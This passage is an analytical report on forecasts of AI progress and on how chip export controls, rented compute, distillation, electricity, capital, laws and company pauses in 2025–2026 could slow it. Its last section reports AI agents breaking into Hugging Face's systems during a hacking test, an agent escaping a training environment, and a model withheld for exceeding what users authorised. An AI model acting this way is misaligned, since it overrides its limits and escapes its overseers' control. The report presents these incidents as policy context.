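Forecasts of AI capability face the same uncertainty over shorter periods. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) examined how slower growth in developers' computing power would affect progress. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon of the best systems doubled every seven months, and the computing power OpenAI used for training and experiments grew at almost the same rate.

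In their model, the time horizon depends on the computing used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also use computing. They assume that computing, rather than the number of researchers, limits how fast algorithms improve. Once progress is steady, this gives

growth of the time horizon = k × (1 + r) × growth of computing,

where k is the percentage by which the time horizon rises with 1% more training compute, and r is the percentage by which algorithms improve with 1% more compute for experiments. The 1 in the formula stands for the direct effect of larger training runs, and r for the indirect effect of better algorithms. They estimate k at about 0.45, and earlier research puts r at about 0.95. Together these imply that a 1% increase in computing raises the time horizon by about 0.9%, which fits the similar growth rates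 in OpenAI's record.

If k and r stay constant, halving the growth of computing halves the growth of the time horizon. This is a slowdown rather than a fixed delay, and the effect is the same whether the cause is a law, a power shortage or cautious investors. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that progress would still slow by about 45% even if OpenAI kept hiring at its recent pace and researchers could make up for some of the missing compute.

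They tested part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, but do not consider the test decisive. Within each family, developers used much the same methods but different amounts of compute. As the model predicts, a given percentage increase in compute came with a roughly constant percentage increase in the time horizon. The relationship held over about four orders of magnitude but weakened slightly for the largest models.

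The estimates of possible delays are based on OpenAI's own spending plans, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under those plans, an AI system that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend suggests. If it has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins. If larger training runs also bring diminishing returns, the delay for week-long tasks rises from two years to seven.

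These dates are based on the older trend. Anthropic reports that the doubling time has since fallen to about four months. The world's stock of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022, so faster growth in the number of chips does not explain the change. Companies may be devoting more of their chips to frontier models, or may have found better training methods. AI may also have begun to speed up AI research, in which case the model leaves out a growing part of the process.

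### If software can sustain the acceleration

Whitfill and colleagues rule out a software-only singularity by assuming that AI researchers can achieve nothing extra without more compute. Other economists allow AI to do research itself. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine two kinds of feedback. AI improves the software and chips it runs on, and it increases output, which pays for more research and chips.

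In their model, growth becomes explosive if AI takes over 13% of the tasks in every sector, including research. Their column, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, explains that 8% would be enough to double the long-run growth rate, so five percentage points of automation separate fast but steady growth from a singularity. They also find that automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in producing ordinary goods. A government that wanted to stay below the threshold could therefore achieve far more by restricting automated chip design than by protecting the same share of jobs in shops or factories.

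One simulation by Davidson and colleagues, with complete automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere, produces a singularity within six years. Those six years begin only once AI has taken over software research. The simulation also leaves out bottlenecks by assuming that more AI labour can always make up for a shortage of human labour. Davidson and colleagues consider bottlenecks important, but they argue that growth could still become explosive if AI took over new tasks quickly enough. They add that an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to reach the singularity, which the equation at the start of this section also implies when e is close to zero.

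Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether the feedback in AI research is already strong enough. They call an acceleration "self-sustaining" if progress keeps getting faster without any more compute or human researchers. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. The condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is

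(return to research) × (extra research effort per index point) × (index points gained from better algorithms) > 1.

The first number compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have been tripling each year, so the return is 1. They put the last number at 6.5, so a 1% gain in efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points. If each point makes AI research 15% more productive, that rise adds about 1% to research effort, just enough to produce another 1% gain in efficiency. Below 15%, each gain leads to a smaller one and the acceleration fades.

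Anthropic employees reported being four times as productive with Claude as without it. Claude had gained about 16 index points since early 2025, when it gave engineers little or no measurable help. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high. Technical workers in a wider survey reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would be only 2% to 4% per point.

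Two of the researchers call the calculation "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026), the research group that measures time horizons. One reason is that 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. Another is that estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely, and Cunningham and colleagues cite one in which efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using that figure, with growth in research effort unchanged, lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold. The researchers say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

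An acceleration might also end quickly. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI research agent to a robot that picks only the apples within its reach. For example, if a piece of software already runs at half its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. As AI improves the easy parts, the remaining parts limit progress more.

Even a lasting acceleration could be narrow. AI might become very good at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, but improve much more slowly at work that is harder to judge. Such an intelligence explosion could happen with little economic growth. A government would then learn very little about what was happening inside the laboratories from slow diffusion of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

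### Where policy enters the models

Whether limits on chips could stop an acceleration depends largely on whether AI researchers can make up for missing compute. If they cannot, progress stays tied to the supply of chips, as Whitfill and colleagues assume. If they can, and the feedback exceeds the threshold, progress could keep accelerating on the chips developers already have, although a limit on new chips would still reduce the number of AI researchers and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how far researchers and compute can replace each other was inconclusive.

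Rules on deployment could also matter. AI companies need revenue, or investors who expect revenue, to buy more chips. A law that kept AI out of hospitals would therefore somewhat slow the development of new models, as long as progress depended on more compute. Cunningham and colleagues left this economic feedback out of their calculation, partly because they expect it to work more slowly. They also note that political opposition, for example to new data centres, could stop an acceleration that is technically possible.

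The numbers behind these models differ greatly in quality:

| Quantity | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the AI chip stock | About 3.3 times a year | Measured |
| Growth of staff at leading AI companies | 2 to 3 times a year | Measured, but includes people who do no research |
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | 3 to 10 times a year | Inferred from test results and uncertain estimates of training compute |
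| Effect of better algorithms on capability | 6.5 index points per unit of log efficiency | Measured for compute and assumed to be the same for algorithms |
| Effect of capability on research effort | At most about 9% per index point | Guessed from employees' own reports |
| Ability of AI researchers to replace compute | Unknown | Guessed |
| Return on research in the whole economy | 0.32 | Estimated from American history, without AI researchers |
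| Cost of an AI worker | $15,000 | Guessed from the computing done by a brain |

Even some of the better-founded figures have wide margins of error. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient each year, but their 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 37 times. The table doesn't give the effect of any law because none of these models estimates one. The models either assume a path for compute or automation and calculate what follows, or rely on an informal judgment of the strength of regulation, as Erdil and Besiroglu's does.

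AI companies could supply some of the missing numbers. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They also suggest that companies randomly vary how much staff and compute each research team gets, which would show how well one replaces the other.

Governments have a reason to want these figures early. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the feedback in AI self-improvement to the reproduction number of an epidemic. When the number is above one, each improvement leads to a larger total effect over later generations of AI, but the number can pass one before anyone sees progress speed up. Progress can also be rapid when the number is below one, for instance because companies are buying more chips. A government that waited for visible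 acceleration might therefore act too late, and one that reacted to every burst of progress might restrict AI when no self-sustaining acceleration had begun.

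## Control of chips, electricity, capital and models

How much a government can change the growth of computing power depends on who controls the chips, the electricity, the money and the finished models. Some restrictions have probably delayed AI systems, while others have mainly made computing more expensive or moved it to another country. The best evidence comes from American attempts to slow Chinese AI, because analysts can compare restricted developers with unrestricted ones.

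### Chips

American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the world's advanced AI chips but rarely make them. Factories in Taiwan make most of them, as former US official Chris McGuire explains in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the most advanced chipmaking machines. American, Taiwanese or Dutch authorities could therefore each interrupt the supply. China has a separate, much smaller chip industry.

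Dependence on Taiwan could matter more than any export rule. China claims the island, and a war or blockade could stop deliveries to every company that relies on Nvidia. Developers could keep training models on the chips they already had, but growth in computing power would largely stop until other factories took over. In the compute-slowdown model described earlier, progress depends on that growth. Chinese developers would suffer too, because they also use American chips, which 80,000 Hours expects to provide about two-thirds of their computing power by the end of 2027.

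The American and Dutch governments have blocked sales of ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines to China since 2019. In October 2022 the United States also restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips. It tightened the rules a year later because Chinese companies were ordering chips through foreign affiliates, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. In December 2024 it extended the restrictions to the very fast memory that AI chips need.

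American policy then became less consistent. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, but allowed them again a few months later. In January 2026 it approved sales to China of the much stronger H200. Beijing objected because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and by late 2026 Chinese policy was the main obstacle to importing an H200. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that China has in effect blocked H200 imports, though many of the chips are said to be in storage in Hong Kong.

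Controls on machines and memory have probably had a more lasting effect than controls on finished chips. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, could use Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, has begun producing the type of memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Mint. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world.

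The bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. That share is a poor guide to how much computing China will have, because it also rises when imports fall. Even so, China's factories are improving, and CEPA's *America's AI advantage depends on competition and compute* argues that export controls give American companies only a few years. A few years matter a lot in a forecast, because if a singularity were due in 2030, a restriction that lasted until 2031 would have had its full effect on which country got there first.

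### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies have found several ways around the controls. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design graphics cards that fell just below the legal limits. In one case, smugglers replaced the Nvidia labels on chips with those of an invented brand. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that smuggled chips provide about a fifth of China's AI computing power, according to Mint.

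Chinese companies could use Nvidia's best chips without smuggling them by renting them abroad. Until November 2026, American rules stopped Nvidia from selling these chips to a Chinese company but did not stop that company from using them in a foreign data centre. 80,000 Hours describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 with training data on hard drives in their suitcases. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with a trained model, so the export controls moved their training abroad and added travel costs.

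The US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' renting of computing abroad on 16 November 2026, after a scandal over diverted Nvidia chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains that suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Operators that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

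ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's AI computing power, but a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models, because the rented chips sit in larger clusters. That third is equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to install 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which would have roughly doubled the rented supply. The US Commerce Department returned the applications without a decision.

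In ChinaTalk's model, for every ten percentage points of rented computing that the rule actually stops, China's supply of computing power is slightly more than a month behind by the end of 2028. The rule would therefore have to stop somewhat more than half of rented computing to cause the six-month delay in the title. This delay is in computing power, not in what Chinese models can do.

Nobody yet knows how much the rule will stop. It exempts computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the videos or products a user sees. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is probably the largest customer of the company that runs Malaysia's two biggest data-centre sites, so a generous reading of the exemption could leave much of that computing in Chinese hands. The rule also does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia.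 Intermediaries in Japan or Kazakhstan might also rent chips on behalf of Chinese companies.

Enforcement can work when a foreign government helps. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Some servers may have reached China by other routes instead, so total supply probably fell by less.

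### What a sixteenfold advantage is worth

The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals, even counting what those rivals rent abroad. The Institute for Progress estimated that this should put the American developers about 13 months ahead, but that Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on a more capable model's answers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports both estimates.

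In this estimate, a sixteenfold difference in computing power, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, so each doubling is worth 3.25 months. Distillation is worth 6.5 months, the same as two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

The growth rates in the previous section, 3.3-fold a year for the stock of AI chips and 3.5-fold for the efficiency of algorithms, give a rough check on the 13 months. Together, these raise effective computing power about 11.6-fold each year. A developer with 16 times less computing but equally good algorithms is then

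ln 16 / ln 11.6 ≈ 1.13 years

behind, or nearly 14 months. But estimates of algorithmic progress range from threefold to tenfold a year, which would put the lead anywhere from 14.5 months down to 9.5.

The sixteenfold figure is uncertain too. The Federal Reserve (2025) put the American share of high-end AI computing at 74% and the Chinese share at 14%, a ratio of only 5.3. At 3.25 months per doubling, that would give a lead of 7.8 months and leave almost nothing for distillation to explain. However, the Federal Reserve's figures cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputers and end in July 2025. National totals are also a poor guide to the computing used in a single training run. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that both countries divide their chips among many companies, and that what matters is how much computing one project has.

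*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, defines the gap between countries as the time one takes to develop capabilities another already has, which is the measure that matters for dating a singularity. On the research group Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, Chinese models were an average of seven months behind American ones in data up to about December 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a later Epoch comparison that put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

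Thirteen months minus 6.5 fits these measurements very well, but the agreement may be partly due to shared data. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the Institute for Progress based its estimate on the same Epoch index. The institute's estimate for distillation also relies on little evidence, including experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that in one of these, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's best model. This shows that distillation can help a weak model a great deal, but not how much it helps a model already close to the frontier.

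User preferences suggest a much smaller gap. The Next Web (2026) reported from Stanford's AI Index that the difference between the best American and Chinese models had "collapsed to 2.7%" by March 2026. That percentage compares scores of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a website where people choose between two answers without knowing which model wrote them. The percentage means very little because the scale's zero is arbitrary, but the 39-point difference means that users prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Users may well be unable to tell two models apart on everyday questions even if only one of them could complete a week of programming.

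### Have the restrictions delayed any model?

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, missed its November 2026 target for releasing its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. Reduced access to chips, which Tom's Hardware blames for the delay, can hardly be the whole explanation, because the rule on rented computing took effect only on 19 November. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a person familiar with the matter partly blamed American safeguards against distillation and expected the chip rule to push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

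Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, is more exposed because it trains mainly on rented foreign chips. It has released a major model about every six months, but it expects the next one to take 12 months or more if it loses all its foreign computing. In that case, its next flagship might arrive around the middle of 2027. Tencent's president has also said that his company will train its models more slowly.

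These are the most direct reports of a restriction delaying AI models, but most of them are predictions, and several come from unnamed people. A company that is late for ordinary reasons may also blame the US government. The Moonshot estimate assumes that the company loses all access to foreign computing, but it is already looking for chips to rent in Europe.

Companies introduced the safeguards against distillation without any new law. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect users who collect answers in bulk. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has reduced the data harvested by distillers by 90–99%, and Hindustan Times reports that it may cost the company 5–7% of its revenue. However, a 90% cut in data may reduce the benefit to distillers by less than 90%, since a model may learn the most from the first examples. ChinaTalk notes that developers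 can still see what a model does when it writes code, because it usually edits files and runs tests on their own computers. Chinese developers can train on these actions without seeing the reasoning behind them.

Safeguards against distillation and limits on rented chips affect different stages of training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the safeguards will have an effect sooner, because they make it harder to refine existing models. The chip limits matter more for pretraining, the long and expensive first stage that produces a new flagship model.

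The measured gap between Chinese and American models does not yet show what the chip controls achieved. The United States tightened the controls repeatedly between 2022 and 2024, yet NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports a British government study that found the best Chinese open models moved closer to the frontier in 2026. The gap might have closed entirely without the controls, as the estimate from computing power suggests. But the same gap would also appear if the controls hardly mattered and American companies had more money and experience.

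By late November the gap may have been widening. Tom's Hardware reports that the best public American model scored 65 on a widely used index and the best Chinese one scored 47. But the index's publisher had recently changed its methods, which slightly lowered Chinese scores, and American companies had just released better models. So even if the gap has grown, the new restrictions may not be the cause.

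### If American developers slowed down

ChinaTalk's analysis challenges the argument that a rival would simply overtake a country that slowed down, by examining what Chinese developers would do with less American work to follow. It calls following this work "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind a leader. Drafting includes distillation, buying training data more cheaply a few months later, hearing about methods that have already worked, and stealing secrets.

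ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not benefit from following American developers. It also considers a rule that would slow the United States by restricting what its developers can use, such as computing power or AI systems that do research. ChinaTalk concludes that this would use up a good part of the lead but probably not all of it, because each step in capability requires a multiple of the computing power needed for the previous one.

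The Institute for Progress's numbers show how this works. Suppose that American developers give up part of their computing once, and Chinese developers keep all of theirs:

| Computing that American developers keep | American advantage | Lead if distillation is worth a fixed 6.5 months | Lead if distillation always recovers half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 times | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
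| Half | 8 times | 3.3 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 times | None | 3.3 months |

Giving up half their computing would therefore shorten American developers' lead by two to three months. The second assumption in the table is more plausible for large cuts, since nobody can copy a model that does not exist. A lasting limit on growth would shorten the lead much more than a single cut. If American computing stopped growing while Chinese computing grew 3.3-fold each year, the sixteenfold advantage would disappear after about 2.3 years. Export controls might prevent Chinese computing from growing that fast.

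In ChinaTalk's second scenario, American companies develop models as fast as before but hold each one back for six more months to test it. If Chinese developers depended entirely on released models, they would fall six months further behind the best unreleased American model and stay just as far behind the best released one. If they did not depend on American models at all, they would almost catch up with the released models but stay just as far behind the best unreleased one. A rule like this, which applies only at public release, would not delay an intelligence explosion inside a company.

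Some of ChinaTalk's numbers don't fit together well. It suggests that the true American lead is about two months longer than Epoch's figure of seven months, because American companies keep their best models private for a while. It also thinks drafting is worth somewhat more than the 6.5 months from distillation. Together, these figures would put China more than 15 months behind without drafting, but the estimate from computing power is 13 months. Better American methods could account for the difference. ChinaTalk thinks American developers probably have them, but gives no measurement of how much they add.

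Several researchers doubt that Chinese progress depends this much on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Beren (2026) accepts in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that answers from frontier models are a good way to start teaching a model to reason, but argues that they are far from the main cause of Chinese progress. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that distillation can improve a model only so much, and pointed to original Chinese methods that American researchers recognise. Moonshot also denies that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation and attributes them to a new design. If they are right, an American slowdown would slow Chinese developers less than ChinaTalk expects.

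Ideas also spread without distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months, even though little information about it was public. Knowing that something is possible may persuade other developers to work on it. This supports ChinaTalk's view that followers benefit from a leader, but it also means that safeguards against copying a model's answers can remove only part of that benefit.

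The estimates also mostly leave out the possibility that China changes its behaviour. According to the AI Futures Project, DeepSeek has barely 1% of the world's advanced computing. If the Chinese government combined several companies' chips in one project with four times the computing any of them has now, the project would gain 6.5 months on the Institute for Progress's scale, which equals the whole present American lead. An American slowdown might give Beijing a reason to try this, because catching up would look possible.

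The American government might not slow down even if ChinaTalk were right. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian reports that nobody she asked in Washington could say clearly how large a lead would be enough. She argues that Americans keep finding new reasons to think China is winning, even though its models have consistently trailed in tests.

### Electricity and sites

Electricity supply is more local than chip supply. Power companies, grid operators and local planning authorities decide whether a data centre can open, and most of them have no AI policy. The International Energy Agency expects American data centres to use 426 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 9% of the country's electricity, according to SAN's *The US is winning the AI race*. This is an average demand of about 49 gigawatts.

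China can build power stations much faster than the United States, and in 2025 it added ten times as much capacity, more than 540 gigawatts. This somewhat overstates China's advantage, because solar and wind plants produce far less than their full capacity over a year, and most of the new power serves homes and factories. Still, electricity does not seem to limit Chinese AI. Plentiful power even helps with the country's chip shortage, because China can more easily run larger numbers of less efficient chips.

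The effect of restricting data centre sites depends mostly on whether developers can build elsewhere. If one American state stops approving data centres and a neighbouring state accepts them, the restriction changes their location and perhaps their cost. If nowhere else accepts them, the world loses some computing capacity. When the stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, a permanent loss of 10% of capacity delays any given level of computing by only about a month, and a loss of 25% by about three months.

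A lasting shortage would cause a slowdown instead of a delay. If the stock of computing grew 2.5-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold, its growth would be about 23% slower. In the compute-slowdown model, a capability due in 24 months would then take about 31. The total computing that enters service each year would be better evidence of a slowdown than counts of cancelled data centres, which cannot establish it because a company may apply in several places and build in only one.

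South-East Asia has data centres that Chinese customers are no longer allowed to use. Tom's Hardware reports that the November rule has left data centres there with spare capacity. Almost all the foreign computing that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is in three places in the Malaysian state of Johor. This makes it easy for inspectors to find, although it is harder to know who is using it. 80,000 Hours argues that somebody else will buy the chips that Chinese customers can no longer rent, most likely an American company, because companies such as Amazon cannot meet demand. So the rule could slow Chinese AI and slightly speed up American AI. If the date of a singularity depends on the most advanced American AI, the rule might bring that date forward.

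### Capital

Chips and power stations are expensive, so investors also influence how fast AI develops. Heffernan cites Goldman Sachs projections that the largest American technology companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, roughly 7.5 times as much as the largest Chinese ones (about $102 billion).

Private investment in AI differed even more in 2025, with $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. These figures leave out Chinese government funds, and the gap in spending by large companies is much smaller. This makes the spending comparison misleading in SAN's conclusion that China nearly matched American models while spending 23 times less.

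MacKenzie's work on expectations suggests that the mere prospect of a strict law may drive investors away. A fall in share prices is weak evidence of this, because prices also respond to interest rates, profits and rival products.

Even a very large fall in share prices may not slow AI progress. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones and claimed that training it had cost only $6 million. Investors feared that developers would need fewer expensive chips, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day, the largest such loss in American stock market history. The companies that buy Nvidia's chips still spent much more afterwards, and the time horizon of AI systems soon began to double faster. Companies such as Google and Microsoft can pay for data centres largely from their existing profits, so a fall in share prices does not immediately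 leave them short of money.

Falling confidence is more dangerous for a developer that depends on its next round of funding. Mint reports that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai do not make a profit and have to release new models to keep raising money. Restrictions on chips could therefore delay their models, which would bring in less money and leave them able to rent fewer chips. Alibaba and Tencent have other businesses to pay for research and are believed to have large stocks of Nvidia chips. The same restrictions might therefore leave China with fewer developers, each with more computing power, and slow the best Chinese model less than the number of failed companies would suggest.

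To show that investors' fears had slowed AI, a researcher would need to find cancelled chip orders or smaller training runs, followed by models that arrived later than expected. Data centres take years to plan and build, so a fall in share prices late in 2026 could have little effect on computing power before 2027.

### Open and restricted models

A finished model is much easier to move than the chips that trained it. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so that anyone can download and run it. Most of the leading Chinese companies do this. According to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, about 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, are based on Chinese originals.

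The lag between open and closed models limits how long a government can keep a capability from the public by regulating closed models alone. A study by the UK's AI Security Institute, described by NDTV, found that the best Chinese open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute tested cyber skills, so the lag may be different in other fields. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, estimated in September 2026 that open models were three to six months behind. If a law had withheld a closed model from the public for a year, people could probably have downloaded an equivalent within that year.

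Not everyone who downloads a model can run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, about the memory of ten H200 chips. Serving millions of users would take far more chips. Export controls on chips therefore still limit how widely people can use a powerful open model, even though they cannot limit who has a copy.

The effect of open release on the frontier is harder to measure. Other developers can save time by studying open models and building on them. But open models are usually behind the best closed ones, so they help followers more than leaders. They may slow the leaders slightly by taking customers, or speed them up if the competition leads them to spend more. Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones do not show which effect is larger.

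China's policy on open release could also change. In July 2026, days after the release of Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping committed to open source in a speech in Shanghai. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, three analysts discuss whether this commitment will last and consider futures ranging from almost no restriction to full nationalisation of AI. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, thinks a major security incident could persuade Beijing to restrict open release. Beijing could restrict only future models, because nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

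The US government, by contrast, was able to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 because those models ran only on computers that Anthropic controlled. The brief suspension would have delayed a foreign company that relied on the models, and it removed one source of model answers for distillation. But Anthropic could still use the models to develop their successors.

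## Laws, company pauses and US–China talks in 2025 and 2026

No American or European law prohibits an AI company from using its newest model to develop the next one. But in 2026 two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, each paused some of their work for a few weeks, and both then asked for limits that would also apply to their rivals. These pauses are the closest so far to a test of whether restraint slows AI.

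### What the laws restrict

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In the four years before he wrote, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The European Union's AI Act is an example of slow policymaking. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared, and could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

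The EU AI Act legally requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The European Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover and can order a model off the European market. But the Act largely exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market. It would therefore mostly not apply to a model that a company used only for its own research, and an intelligence explosion would probably begin with such a model.

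In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI. Rules for uses such as hiring and lending moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and rules for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2028. These rules cover deployment, so postponing them may help businesses adopt AI sooner. The delay affects the speed of research only indirectly, through developers' revenue.

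California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents within 15 days. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, which goes further than the European law. But SB 53 does not limit what developers may train or use, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation. The blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy the law while keeping another as its real policy.

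New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. A 2025 Illinois law is stricter but much narrower. It bans companies from offering AI therapy, with fines of up to $10,000, but does not regulate the models themselves.

None of these laws has visibly changed the pace of AI development. The paperwork they require is a small burden for a frontier developer, and a slowdown of a few days would be too small to detect with any available measure.

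### The White House accord and Congress

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It sets no limit on training, so a company could keep every promise and still develop models as fast as before.

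Congress has not passed a comparable law, and much of its debate has been over whether to stop states from passing their own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Amodei now says a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further. However, the Spanish-language news site Diario TI notes that a draft bill by Anthropic, which became public in October, would have overridden state laws.

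Amodei also supports three bills on chips, which thezvi lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. They concern exports, so they would slow Chinese developers but not American ones. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would apply within the United States. It would forbid companies to deploy the most advanced systems without taking part in a federal testing programme and fine them at least $1 million for each day of violation, but it would not restrict training. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its supporters have to introduce it again.

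### What the companies stopped

The pauses followed a series of incidents. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents that were supposed to be taking a hacking test broke into the systems of the model-sharing website Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI said it had slowed down while it made its research environments more secure, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In September, another agent escaped from a training environment, and OpenAI stopped much more of its work.

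In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model. He said no incident had prompted the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it stopped | What went on or followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned training run | The large run started on 28 August, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
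| Late September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Work on less capable models was outside the pause; training resumed by mid-November, without internet access |
| Late September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, from November to January at the earliest | Smaller-scale research continued, and staff moved to safety and security |
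| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models; full internal use of one of them | Anthropic had updated its Mythos and Fable models in the preceding months |

OpenAI's September pause covered the most because it stopped training and some internal use, the two stages that most laws don't restrict. It lasted about eight weeks at most, since Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that training had "only recently resumed" when GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

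OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within what users had authorised. Customers got GPT-6.2 Astra instead, only two and a half to seven weeks after the October date when they would have had GPT-6.1. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new models do better on demanding tasks while producing less text. If GPT-6.2 is also more capable than the version it replaced, the delay in the capabilities available to the public was even shorter.

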